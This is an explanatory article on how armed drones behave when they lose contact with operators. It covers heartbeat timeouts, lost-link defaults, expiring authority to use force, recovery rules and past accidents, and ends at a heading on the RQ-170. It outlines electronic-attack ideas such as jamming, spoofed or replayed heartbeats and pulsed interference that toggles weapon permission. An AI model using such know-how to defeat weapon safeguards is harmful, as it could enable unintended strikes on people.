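# What armed drones and robots do when they lose contact, and authority to use force that expires

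## The problem of an armed machine that cannot hear its commanders

An armed drone is an aircraft that carries a weapon but no crew. Its operators fly it, or supervise it while it flies itself, from a control station that may be a tablet in a trench or a cabin on another continent. They send it orders by radio. Armed ground robots and boats work in much the same way. When a machine stops receiving valid messages from its controllers, whatever the cause, engineers call this lost link. The machine still has fuel, speed and a weapon, and it follows its default, the behavior that people set in advance for a lost link.

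The United States first fired a Hellfire missile from a Predator drone in February 2001. Barrie, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy*, counted at least 20 countries with armed drones. They also warned that drones designed for counter-insurgency are far less suited to a war between states, where the opponent can contest the airspace. Such an opponent can also attack the communications link, deliberately triggering whatever the drone does by default when it loses contact. Losing the link also raises the question of how long permission to use force should outlast contact with the people who gave it. One approach is to make the permission expire unless people keep renewing it.

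### One silence, several meanings

Suppose a drone is twelve minutes' flight from a target that a commander has approved. The control station has been sending it a heartbeat, a short message repeated at regular intervals to show that the sender is still present. The last heartbeat arrives at 14:00, and after that the drone's receiver picks up no valid messages.

The most ordinary causes of lost contact involve no enemy. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a training page for civilian drone pilots, lists interference, equipment malfunction, terrain and excessive distance. An analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), said that sharp maneuvers and steep dives can also break the link, as can Russian jamming. Many attacks end in a steep dive, so the link may fail without any jamming in the seconds when a late order to stop would matter.

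An enemy may also have cut the link, either by jamming it or by destroying the control station. Jamming drowns a radio signal in interference, leaving the receiver with nothing usable. Barrie and colleagues noted that the second Libyan civil war showed that ground-control stations are valuable and vulnerable targets, and that hitting them is one way to weaken an opponent's drone force.

The drone's own operators sometimes stop transmitting deliberately, because a transmitter gives away its position. Commanders may also be trying to call off the attack, because a bus has pulled up beside the target or a ceasefire has begun, but their order to turn back does not arrive. This can happen alongside any of the other causes of lost contact. Even if the drone can tell that a hill or a jammer is blocking the signal, it cannot tell from that whether anyone has sent an order.

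In all of these cases, the aircraft receives no valid messages. Some receivers can measure strong interference, which is evidence of jamming rather than of a ridge blocking the signal, but no instrument on board can measure whether the commander still wants the strike. Software that gets the same input will take the same action, so somebody has to choose one action for all of these cases before takeoff, without knowing which will occur.

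According to George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a project with the research organization MITRE, an uncrewed aircraft that loses its link follows pre-programmed procedures until contact returns or the flight ends safely. In civil aviation, manufacturers and operators use different procedures, so what the aircraft does depends on who chose them. In a NASA simulation of air traffic control, Fern and colleagues tested three procedures then in use. Under the first, the aircraft turned back toward base a minute after the loss; under the second, it turned back after eight minutes; and under the third, it stayed on its planned mission path. The drone in the example would turn around at 14:01 under the first procedure, turn around at 14:08 under the second, and continue to the target under the third.

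A preset procedure can go wrong. Flying's *Loss of Control Occurs on Drones Too* reported that the lost-communications system on a Vapor 55 drone seems to have worked improperly during a test flight in New South Wales in September 2016.

### Movement and the use of force

Civil procedures for lost contact determine only where the aircraft goes. The default for an armed machine must also determine whether it may use its weapon while nobody can reach it. These two choices are independent. A drone can fly on toward the target area with its weapon locked, or circle in place while still permitted to fire at whatever matches its target description.

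Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that designers define a "degraded-mode floor" before the mission. Under it, a weapon that loses permission to engage may keep permission to navigate, sense, track a target, relay data or return to a designated area.

The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, required that if communications degraded or failed, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select and engage targets that nobody had previously selected. The rule did not restrict the flight path or prohibit an attack on a target that an operator had already chosen. The 2023 directive, which replaced the 2012 version, has no such clause.

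Four defaults cover most cases. The last two columns of the table compare each default with what the commanders currently want, which the machine cannot observe.

| Default | Movement | Weapon | If commanders still want the attack | If commanders want it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Goes back to base or to a set point | Locked | The attack fails; the vehicle may survive | The attack stops |
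| Loiter | Circles or waits at a set place | Locked until contact returns | The attack waits for as long as fuel lasts | The attack stops |
| Hold fire | Carries on along its route | Locked | The attack fails; the vehicle may still observe | The attack stops |
| Continue | Carries on to the target | Usable | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead against their wishes |

Return, loiter and hold fire are fail-safe with respect to the weapon, meaning that it is not used after a failure or loss of contact. They differ in what happens to the vehicle. Of the four options, only "continue" can carry out an attack without contact, whether or not the attack is wanted.

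An armed machine's hardware limits what it can do when it loses contact. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that can wait in the air before it strikes. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) explained that this gives the operator time to decide when and what to hit. Users do not expect to recover the aircraft after the mission. Returning may therefore be impossible or dangerous, and waiting is useful only if the operator can still send it a decision.

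Militaries see drawbacks to locking a weapon. The Department of Defense directive calls for designs that minimize failures that could lead to unintended engagements, but according to its glossary, this does not mean reducing risk to the minimum by never engaging targets. The goal is to keep risk acceptable while still accomplishing the mission.

### Remote control, supervision and autonomy

The effect of losing a link depends on what people were using it to do. Under the directive, a remotely operated platform is actively controlled by an operator who is not aboard. If the link fails, nobody is flying the platform or aiming its weapons, so its default behavior has to determine everything it does.

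A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The category still includes weapons that do a good deal by themselves, such as "fire and forget" missiles and weapons with terminal guidance, which steer themselves toward a target in the last part of the flight. If the link fails before the operator has selected a target, the weapon is not permitted to attack anything, but if it fails just afterward, the weapon may be technically able to complete the attack. Whether it does depends on its default response to losing contact.

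An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive includes operator-supervised systems in this class, in which a person can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The operator needs a communication link to do this. If the link is lost and the weapon's software changes nothing in response, the weapon is operating without supervision.

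*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a test in which a Swedish drone picked out and struck a target, relying on a map that people had drawn, while a pilot stood by with a working link. The test demonstrated target selection under supervision, but it did not settle what the drone should do once the pilot can no longer reach it.

When an armed machine loses contact, how much of it is automated matters less than whether a person must start a strike or can only stop one. Losing the link prevents a strike that a person must start, but a strike that proceeds unless someone objects will go ahead, because no objection can reach the machine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, covered revised, unpublished US targeting doctrine. The doctrine contrasts current practice, in which a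 human initiates actions, with future systems in which AI would initiate them and humans would monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

That assurance describes practice and goes further than the written policy. Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does. The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". President Trump ordered an updated directive in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would reduce the risks if the new text limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise that judgment.

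### Two radio channels and two ways to attack them

Armed drones commonly depend on two separate kinds of radio signal. The command link connects the drone to its control station, usually carrying orders to the drone and video, position and status back. Satellite navigation, such as GPS, runs one way. Satellites broadcast timed signals, and a receiver on the drone computes its position from them.

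A drone's command link and its navigation can fail separately. A drone that loses only the command link still knows its position and can fly home. One that has lost both may be unable to carry out the default action its designers chose. Monitor.hr's *Kad dron odluči otići "na svoju ruku"*, a short digest about ordinary drones, noted that automatic return relies on a working GPS receiver and compass, and that a drone without navigation data drops into a manual mode and drifts with the wind. Combat drones have partial substitutes for GPS. 24 Канал reported on Ukrainian drones that navigate by camera when Russian forces jam it.

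Jamming blocks a drone's signals, while spoofing sends false ones that its receiver accepts as genuine. A jammer can cut the command link or leave the drone without a satellite position. A spoofer can try to insert forged orders into the command link or give the drone a false position, which may make it return to the wrong place. The drone's software can detect that a signal has vanished, but a successful forgery sets off no alarm, so the drone doesn't start its default behavior for a lost link.

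Forged orders and undelivered orders also require different defenses. Authentication, a cryptographic check that a message came from someone who holds the right secret key, lets a drone reject a forged order. It does not help a genuine order arrive, so a commander with a secure stop command may still be unable to deliver it.

### Legal authority and the permission state

Oktenli's article begins by distinguishing legal authority from a permission state. Legal authority belongs to commanders and operators, not to an autonomous weapon. The weapon's permission state is the set of actions that its software may carry out without fresh human input.

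People can change the authority to strike at once, by a decision, but the machine's permission to fire changes only when the software changes it. The two can therefore differ between 14:00 and 14:12. If the commander calls off the strike at 14:03 and the order does not arrive, the machine still has permission to fire without the authority, and it can kill people whom nobody any longer means to attack. The default might also lock the weapon at 14:01 while the commander still wants the strike, which can leave friendly troops without the support they were counting on.

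According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security in July 2026, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous systems "by doctrine and policy alone". Crews must follow such a rule, but it restrains a weapon they can no longer reach only if engineers have also written it into the weapon's permission state.

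### Revocation and expiry

Revocation and expiry are the two basic ways to bring the permission state back into line with a commander who has changed his mind. Revocation is an order that withdraws an authorization before its term ends, and it works only if the machine receives it. Expiry is a time limit set when the authorization is issued, so the software needs only a clock to apply it. An authorization with such a limit is a lease, which lapses at the end of its fixed term unless an authenticated message renews it.

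Suppose the drone in the example has a five-minute lease, last renewed at 14:00. At 14:03, with the target still nine minutes away, the commander decides to stop the attack. The drone does not receive the order, but its permission to strike lapses at 14:05 without any message. If stopping the attack depended on revocation alone, a drone set to continue after losing contact would strike at 14:12.

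Expiry reduces the danger but does not eliminate it. The drone was still permitted to attack for two minutes after the commander's decision, and the strike would have gone ahead if the target had been four minutes away instead of twelve. Permission can outlast a decision to stop by at most the time left on the lease. A shorter lease lowers that maximum but requires more frequent renewals over a link that an enemy may be attacking. The clock must also be trustworthy, which is a reason not to set it solely from satellite signals that someone could spoof.

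The directive already contains something close to a time limit. Weapons must complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators, and a weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. Without a link, such a weapon can only end the engagement. But the limit applies to the engagement as planned. A strike at 14:12, on schedule and in the right place, satisfies it even if the commander called the strike off at 14:03. A lease would prevent that strike because it depends on recent contact rather than on the plan.

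The drawback is that the lease can also stop an attack that everyone on the drone's side still wants. If a jammer blocks the commander's renewal, the lease still lapses at 14:05 and the drone does not attack. Its software cannot tell a blocked renewal from one the commander chose not to send.

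## How a system decides that its link is lost, and that it is back

A drone's software has to decide whether the link has failed using only the time since the last valid message, because it cannot observe the failure directly. If it decides too early, the drone abandons its mission despite having a working link, and if it decides too late, the drone flies on for longer under orders that nobody can change.

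### From heartbeat to timeout

MAVLink is an open messaging protocol for drones and their ground stations. Its heartbeat message carries the sender's identification number, the type of vehicle or device, the flight mode and a status flag. MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol* lets the builders of each system choose the interval between heartbeats, because the right value depends on the radio channel. On radio links, components typically send one heartbeat a second and treat the other side as disconnected after four or five are missed. A ground station has to keep sending heartbeats even when the operator has no orders to give, because the drone could not otherwise distinguish a quiet operator from a broken link.

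The drone's software checks that each heartbeat message is intact and comes from the right station. If it passes, the software resets a timer, which counts up from zero until the next valid heartbeat. If the count reaches the timeout, the software declares the link lost and starts the default behavior.

ArduPilot is an open-source autopilot, the software that flies a drone. According to ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, its fixed-wing version listens for heartbeats from one primary ground station, which it recognizes by an identification number. Without authentication, an enemy could copy that number, jam the real station, and send forged heartbeats that keep resetting an armed drone's timer, so the drone would never start its default. Authentication alone would not stop an enemy from replaying recordings of genuine heartbeats, so each message also needs a counter or time stamp that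 lets the drone reject old ones.

Even a genuine heartbeat may show only that some program is still running. MAVSDK, a software library for building ground stations and similar programs, keeps sending heartbeats after the application using it has frozen. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog* describes a remedy, off by default, that stops the heartbeats unless the application calls a function at regular intervals. It warns against making these calls from a separate timer, which would keep running while everything else was stuck. It also advises at least two calls per timeout period, because late calls leave gaps in the heartbeats and can make the drone declare a healthy link lost. With this remedy, a heartbeat shows that the station's software works, but not that anyone is watching the screen. Railways try to solve a similar problem with attention checks.

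A link can also fail in only one direction. Noise at the ground station may drown out everything the drone sends while the station's heartbeats still reach the drone. The operator can then send orders but has no current video or position to base them on. ArduPilot's fixed-wing software can be set to treat this as a lost link when the radio reports that the ground station is receiving nothing.

### Timeouts in use

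PX4's *Parameter Reference*, the list of settings for an open-source autopilot, gives a separate timeout for each kind of link. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* gives a timeout for a multicopter, a drone with several rotors, that loses contact with its ground station. The manual for the government version of DeltaQuad's commercial drone describes a *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*. All these settings control only flight.

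| System | What has gone silent | Default timeout | Default response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PX4 | The pilot's control sticks | 0.5 seconds | Return, after a short hold |
| PX4 | An external computer that is steering the drone | 1 second | Switch to a manual flight mode |
| PX4 | The ground station | 10 seconds | None |
| ArduPilot multicopter | The ground station | 5 seconds | Depends on the user's settings |
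| DeltaQuad | The telemetry link | 60 seconds | Return |

The stick timeout is so short because the drone keeps applying the last stick position until the timer runs out, as PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* explains. If the pilot was banking left when the signal failed, the drone keeps banking left. *Supported MAVLink Parameters*, from the drone maker Skydio, listed the same half second as a value that users could read but not change. A drone that follows stored waypoints doesn't need constant corrections, so it can wait longer. PX4 users can set the ground-station timeout from 5 to 300 seconds, and the default for high-latency data links is 120 seconds.

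By default, a PX4 drone that loses contact with its ground station carries on as before. The user can set it instead to hold position, return, land, stop its motors or terminate the flight. Terminating the flight switches off the controllers and can release a parachute. The user can also list flight modes in which the software ignores the loss. If two failures call for different responses, PX4 carries out the more severe one, and it ranks landing as more severe than returning.

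ArduPilot offers a similar choice of responses for multicopters, including continuing a stored mission. If the response is set to an invalid value, the drone takes the cautious option and returns to its launch point. But if no ground station has ever connected, the lost-link response stays inactive whatever the settings.

### The price of a short timeout

A short timeout produces false alarms, and their frequency is easy to estimate. Suppose the station sends one heartbeat a second, and the link loses each one with probability *p*, regardless of what happened to the others. The software declares a loss after *k* missed heartbeats in a row. A false alarm then consists of one heartbeat that arrives, which has probability 1 − *p*, followed by *k* that do not, which has probability *p*ᵏ. The rate per second is therefore:

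(1 − *p*) × *p*ᵏ

If a link loses 30% of its heartbeats and the limit is five missed in a row, the false-alarm rate is 0.7 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.0017 per second, roughly six an hour. With a limit of ten, the rate is 0.7 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000004 per second, roughly one every 67 hours. Raising the limit by one multiplies the rate by 0.3, so raising it by five cuts the rate by a factor of about 400.

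A drone twelve minutes from its target has a 70% chance of at least one false alarm with the limit of five, and a 0.3% chance with the limit of ten. After a real loss, the drone flies five seconds longer before reacting with the limit of ten, which is 150 meters at 30 meters a second. With a 60-second timeout, it would fly 1.8 kilometers at the same speed.

Under these assumptions the false alarms are also brief, with the next heartbeat arriving an average of 1.4 seconds after the alarm. Researchers measure the length of false alarms separately from their number. *Quality of Service of an Asynchronous Crash-Recovery Leader Election Algorithm* (2017) measured both for a group of computers that monitored a leader, along with the time they took to notice that the leader had crashed. The computers noticed every crash within a fixed limit, equal to the heartbeat interval plus a safety margin.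 A designer can therefore guarantee a maximum delay in detecting a real failure, but the number of false alarms depends on how the link behaves.

A drone user reported the same problem in *Failsafe Changes*, a thread on ArduPilot's forum. His ground station gave constant alarms while the telemetry on his screen was still updating. Someone replied that the timeout might be too short for his radio and suggested disabling the alarm for the time being. Disabling it would end the false alarms but also leave the drone without a response to a real loss of the ground station.

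The calculation's weak point is its assumption that each loss is independent of the last. Interference tends to come in bursts because a ridge, a sharp turn or a jammer can block the signal for many seconds at a time. If one heartbeat fails to arrive, the next will probably fail too.

| Heartbeats lost | Limit of five | Limit of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, independently | One alarm in 31 hours | One alarm in about 350 years |
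| 30%, independently | 6 alarms an hour | One alarm in 67 hours |
| 50%, independently | 56 alarms an hour | 1.8 alarms an hour |
| 30%, in bursts | 71 alarms an hour | 42 alarms an hour |

In the last row the link still loses 30% of its heartbeats overall, but after each lost heartbeat there is a 90% chance of losing the next. Interruptions begin about 108 times an hour and last ten seconds on average. Doubling the limit cut the alarms by a factor of 400 when losses were independent, but here it removes fewer than half.

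These may not be false alarms. During a ten-second interruption no order could have reached the drone, so the link was down, and the only mistake would be to conclude that it was down for good. Either way, the average loss rate is a poor guide to choosing a timeout. Designers need to know how long interruptions last, which in war depends largely on what the enemy does.

### Slow links and dead links

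Computer scientists have studied the same question for groups of computers that work together by exchanging messages. Each computer uses a component called a failure detector to judge whether another that has stopped sending messages has crashed. *Robust Failure Detection Architecture for Large Scale Distributed Systems* (2009) describes a heartbeat with a timeout as the most common design.

When nothing guarantees a maximum message delay, no timeout can reliably distinguish a crashed partner from a slow one. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) describes this as a classic problem and the distinction as impossible. Suppose the timeout is ten seconds. The partner may have crashed just after its last message, or it may be working normally, with its next message due to arrive in eleven seconds. The receiver gets the same input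 for the first ten seconds either way, so it must reach the same verdict. If it declares a crash, it is wrong about the slow partner. A longer timeout does not solve this, because the message could take longer still, and a receiver that waits until it is certain will wait forever. This applies to a jammed radio link, which has no guaranteed maximum delay.

A clock lets the receiver's software act by a deadline, but it gives no information about why the link is silent. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that computers cannot guarantee agreement if even one of them may crash. *Failure detectors*, a set of Harvard course notes, traces this result to a model in which a computer has no clock and its behavior depends only on the messages it has received. Drones have clocks, so they are closer to a case that *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) describes, in which clocks drift at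 a known and limited rate but messages may still take any length of time.

In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg worked out how much a system can achieve with detectors that make mistakes. They classified detectors by completeness, which means eventually flagging computers that have crashed, and accuracy, which means not flagging computers that are working. A detector can easily achieve completeness alone by always flagging every computer, or accuracy alone by never flagging any. A fixed timeout guarantees completeness, because a permanently dead link always exceeds it, but gives up some accuracy.

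Chandra and Toueg proved that computers can reach agreement even when their failure detectors make infinitely many mistakes. This works because, in their procedures, wrongly suspecting that a computer has failed can delay agreement but cannot make two computers settle on different answers. Similarly, if a drone's software must act on a guess, its first action should be one it can easily undo.

PX4 does something similar for most failures. By default, it holds position for five seconds before carrying out the selected response, which gives the operator time to step in and a lost control signal time to return. A drone might stop and hover after five missed heartbeats, then turn for home if the link doesn't return within five seconds. If each heartbeat had an independent 30% chance of being lost, the drone would hover about six times an hour but turn for home needlessly only about once in 67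 hours, because the turn requires ten missed heartbeats in a row. Locking a weapon, unlike firing it, is as easy to undo as hovering.

Some detectors adjust their own timeouts. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (2026), a comparison of failure detectors on recorded network traffic, describes a design by Chen and colleagues that estimates from recent history when the next heartbeat should arrive, adds a constant safety margin and suspects a failure if no heartbeat arrives by then. An accrual detector outputs a level of suspicion that changes over time instead of a yes-or-no answer. An armed drone could lock its weapon at a low level and turn around at a higher one. But on the battlefield, an enemy who could delay heartbeats slightly more each minute might lengthen an adaptive timeout without setting off an alarm.

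### When the link comes back

When a heartbeat arrives after an interruption, the link may have recovered, or a single message may have got through. The software therefore also needs a rule for deciding when the link is back.

ArduPilot's fixed-wing software handles the loss of the pilot's control signal in two stages. At first the aircraft circles, which may turn it to an angle where reception is better. If the signal returns during this stage, the aircraft resumes what it was doing. If the signal stays lost, the aircraft heads for its launch point, and after that, the flight mode stays the same when the signal returns unless the pilot changes it. ArduPilot's multicopters also stay in return or landing mode after the ground station reconnects. To restore the earlier mode, the pilot has to move the mode switch to another position and back. PX4 follows the same pattern for faults in satellite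 navigation. The mission resumes if the fault clears during the initial hold, but once a return has begun, it continues even if the fault clears.

These rules allow automatic recovery only from a short interruption. After a longer one, the aircraft has moved and the operator's plans may have changed, so a person has to choose what happens next.

Engineers use a method called hysteresis to stop a system from switching back and forth around a limit. They set a stricter threshold for restoring a state than for withdrawing it. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that small changes around 20 don't switch it. PX4 uses hysteresis for position estimates on drones that hover. By default, the software accepts an estimate once its likely error is below 5 meters, but stops trusting it only when the error exceeds 12.5 meters.

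The equivalent for a radio link is to declare a loss after five missed heartbeats but a recovery only after, say, ten received in a row. This prevents a single lucky message from restoring everything, but it can delay recovery on a poor link. If the link loses 30% of its heartbeats independently, a run of ten takes almost two minutes on average to appear, and a drone using this rule would spend about a sixth of its time treating a usable link as lost. Requiring five in a row would cut the average wait to about 17 seconds.

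### Withdrawing permission at once and restoring it slowly

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli extends this reasoning from the link to the weapon. He proposes that a weapon's permissions should contract immediately when the evidence behind them fails, and expand again only deliberately. That evidence includes the state of the link, navigation, sensor quality and how steadily the weapon is tracking its target.

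Oktenli is concerned about software that treats recovery as the reverse of failure. For example, a munition that loses its link and its satellite position correctly gives up its permission to attack, but regains full permission as soon as the link returns briefly or one clean position update arrives. If the evidence stays close to the threshold, the munition switches repeatedly between higher and lower permissions, which Oktenli calls permission flapping.

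An enemy could deliberately make the link drop and return. Suppose a weapon loses its permission to fire after five seconds of silence and regains it with the first heartbeat. A jammer that pauses just long enough to let one heartbeat through gives the weapon five seconds of permission. The jammer's operator could, for example, time the pause so that the weapon has permission while a decoy is in view. Oktenli adds that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate.

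His proposal has four parts:

1. Designers define what must be true for each class of action. The conditions for navigating, tracking a target, recommending an attack and carrying one out may all differ, and lawyers and commanders should see them before the weapon enters service.
2. Withdrawal and recovery follow separate rules. A mandatory condition that fails takes effect at once, while recovery needs evidence that lasts. One clean sensor frame should not cancel out thirty seconds of corrupted data.
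3. Each restored permission remains tied to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the navigation solution or the software model changes before the weapon fires, the earlier authorization no longer applies.
4. Testers attack the recovery rule itself. They plot the weapon's permissions over time under jamming and spoofing, and check whether any return too early or whether pulsed interference makes them oscillate.

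The Department of Defense already requires some of this testing. Under its Manual 5000.101, which Oktenli cites, testers must expose autonomous systems to electronic attack and adversarial inputs and explore how they behave when degraded. By his account, the permission state over time is not one of the manual's standard measurements. He does not propose one recovery threshold for every weapon, because a short-range defensive system facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a loitering munition near civilians.

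This is a proposal, and the article reports no trials of it. Trials should examine how much jamming it would take to keep the permission from returning. If recovery requires ten heartbeats in a row, then after an initial burst of jamming the enemy has to block only one heartbeat in ten. A rule that accepted any eight out of ten would force the enemy to block three. A slow recovery rule prevents the enemy from switching the permission on, but it can make it easier to keep the permission off, which strengthens the objection that shrinking permissions rewards jamming.

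The kind of evidence may therefore matter more than the amount. Oktenli lists persistent valid data, independent corroboration and fresh operator input as possible conditions for recovery, alone or together. Only the operator's input can show that someone still wants the attack. Suppose the link is down when the commander calls off the strike at 14:03, and it returns at 14:06. A rule that required only ten clean heartbeats could restore the drone's permission to strike by 14:07, even if nobody had resent the order to stop. A rule that required an operator to confirm the attack would keep the weapon locked.

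## Return, loiter, land, self-destruct or fly on: what the vehicle does

Even with its weapon locked, a drone that has lost its link keeps using fuel or battery power, and it will come down somewhere whether or not anyone has chosen the place. Its designers can have it fly home, wait, land at once, destroy itself or continue along its route. The best choice depends on where the drone is, what it carries and whether its crew expected to lose contact.

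### Flying home

To fly home, a drone has to know where it is and where to land. It also needs enough energy for the trip, a route clear of hills and other aircraft, and open ground at the end. DeltaQuad offers the simplest version on its tactical drone, which flies straight to a designated landing place at a set height and lands there. According to the company's manual, many local laws require this response.

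A drone's "home" can be one of several places. Skydio's X10, a small drone that can find its way back with cameras when it has no satellite position, flies to a home point if the operator has set one (Skydio, 2024). Otherwise it goes to the last place where it tracked a subject, or to its launch point if it has tracked nothing since takeoff. If a drone with these rules and no home point had been tracking an enemy soldier, it would land where it last tracked him.

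Returning to base protects the aircraft and the data on board. It may also restore contact, because a direct radio link works again once the drone is close enough. But anyone who watches the drone turn and fly straight can extend its path to estimate where its operators are. Landing somewhere else avoids this, though somebody then has to collect the drone.

The return also depends on software that crews rarely have to use. On August 2, 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes after it took off from Patuxent River in Maryland. The Navy had programmed it to return to base, but FlightGlobal (2010) reported that it flew about 23 miles northwest instead, into the restricted airspace around Washington. According to IEEE Spectrum, the operators needed about 30 minutes to regain control, and the military nearly sent fighters to intercept the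 helicopter.

The operators regained control of the aircraft in flight by switching to another ground control station. The Navy then found a software anomaly that had let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedure, restricted flights and wrote a fix. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reported that a user's action had combined with the software error.

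Other aircraft have not come back. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) described a Predator that on May 13 of that year lost its "return link," the channel that carries data from the aircraft to the ground. The crew could not restore it, the aircraft did not return to its base, and nobody found a crash site. The investigator ruled out weather, icing, crew performance, fuel starvation and maintenance discrepancies, but could not determine the cause.

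About three weeks earlier, another Predator had lost contact and crashed with a Hellfire missile on board, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). The Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation MQ-1B T/N 06-3174, Jalabad, Afghanistan* records that a third, also carrying a Hellfire, disappeared in July 2011 after losing its return link. A fourth vanished in September 2017, and Air Force investigators concluded only that, for unknown reasons, the link had failed and the crew could not re-establish it.

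These reports cannot show how often a return fails, because a Predator that loses its link and lands safely is not investigated as an accident. They do point to a weakness of any default that needs a working aircraft, since an electrical fault, for example, might disable both the radio and the autopilot. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War zones* (2014), which carried a Washington Post investigation, counted more than 400 major crashes of large US military drones since 2001, with mechanical breakdowns, human error and bad weather among the causes.

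### Waiting, then returning

A drone waiting for contact to return hovers if it has rotors and circles if it has fixed wings. It needs energy and a place where it can stay without hitting anything or being shot at. Waiting lets the drone continue its mission if the interruption is short, and the operators know where to look for it. But waiting also uses energy the drone needs to get home.

A drone that is 30 kilometers from base with 40 minutes of battery left needs 25 minutes to fly home at 20 meters a second. If it keeps a five-minute reserve, it can wait ten minutes before leaving. A headwind of 5 meters a second lengthens the flight to 33 minutes and cuts the wait to less than two. A fixed waiting time that works on a calm day can therefore strand the drone on a windy one, so the software has to keep recalculating when the drone must leave.

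DeltaQuad warns of a similar problem with its tactical drone, which circles when an operator pauses it in flight. If the operator has switched off the lost-link response and the link then fails, the drone keeps circling until contact returns or a low battery triggers a different default response.

Many drones combine waiting and returning. When the X10 loses contact, for example, it starts a timer and tries to reconnect. If a pilot was steering it by hand, it stops and hovers, but if it was carrying out an automated task, it continues. When the timer runs out, it flies home and lands. The operator can set how long it waits before returning and how long it waits before landing, or can have it hover instead of returning.

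In January 2017 the US Army lost a Shadow surveillance drone that apparently failed to loiter after losing contact. Fortune (2017) reported that the link dropped during a training exercise in southern Arizona, and that a hiker found the drone ten days later in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado. It had flown about 600 miles, although its normal range was 77. According to the military newspaper Stars and Stripes, drones of this type usually wait in the air for a new link, and the newspaper speculated that the emergency system had failed. The Army gave no explanation. The normal range was presumably the reach of the radio link, and without a working default only fuel limited how far the drone could fly.

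A drone that waits or wanders in shared airspace is also a collision risk. Air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft clear of it only if they can predict its path, and George Mason University noted that the variety of lost-link procedures makes this harder. Standard procedures would help controllers, but in war they would also help an enemy predict where a jammed drone would go.

### Calculating how long to carry on

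Kim, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) worked out the choice mathematically in *Optimal Lost-Link Policies for Unmanned Aircraft*. In their scenario, an uncrewed aircraft loses its link while watching a wildfire alongside crewed aircraft. It earns a reward for continuing the surveillance but risks a malfunction or a collision with a crewed aircraft.

In this kind of mathematics, a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the aircraft might be in. The state has to record at least where the aircraft are and whether the link is working. The best policy has the highest average reward after subtracting losses from accidents.

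Kim and colleagues also allowed for the link to come back, which returns control to the pilot. They modeled the pilot as boundedly rational (he makes reasonable decisions but sometimes errs), so a restored link is worth less than it would be with a perfect pilot.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how these parts fit together. Let *r* be the reward for another minute of surveillance, *q* the chance of an accident in that minute and *C* the cost of an accident. Let *λ* be the chance that the link returns within the minute, and *B* the benefit of regaining it compared with leaving. Staying one more minute is worthwhile if:

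*r* + *λB* > *qC*

Suppose surveillance earns 1 point a minute, regaining the link earns 10 points, and an accident loses 1,000 points and has a 0.2% chance each minute. The right-hand side is then 2, so the aircraft should stay as long as the chance of regaining the link in the next minute is above 10%.

That chance falls as the silence continues. Suppose half of all losses are permanent, and the rest have a 40% chance of ending in any given minute. The chance that the link returns in the next minute is 20% at first. It drops to 15% after one silent minute, because a permanent loss has become more likely, and to just under 11% after two. After three it is 7%, so the best rule is to continue for three minutes and then return, much like the staged default on the X10.

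The pilot's mistakes can change the answer. If they reduce the benefit of regaining the link from 10 points to 4, the left-hand side starts at 1.8 and the aircraft should leave immediately. A wildfire case shows why a modeler would include these mistakes. The U.S. Department of the Interior (2025) described a drone that repeatedly lost its link on the way back from a fire reconnaissance flight, and the pilot became so fixed on the link problem that he stopped assessing the aircraft's position and altitude.

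Kim and colleagues estimated the value of different policies by Monte Carlo simulation, which averages the results of many random flights. Because serious accidents are rare and most simulated flights contain none, the team used multilevel splitting, which copies the runs that come close to an accident and continues each copy separately, with less weight in the average. Splitting made the estimates converge at a 25% higher rate. This figure measures the speed of the calculation and doesn't mean that an aircraft using the policy would have 25% fewer accidents.

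For an armed drone, planners would also have to decide how much weight to give to the drone's capture, the exposure of its base and the loss of a bystander's life. The chance that the link returns would be even harder to estimate because, unlike in the wildfire scenario, someone may be jamming the link deliberately and may have learned how long the drone waits.

### The RQ-170 and Iran's claim

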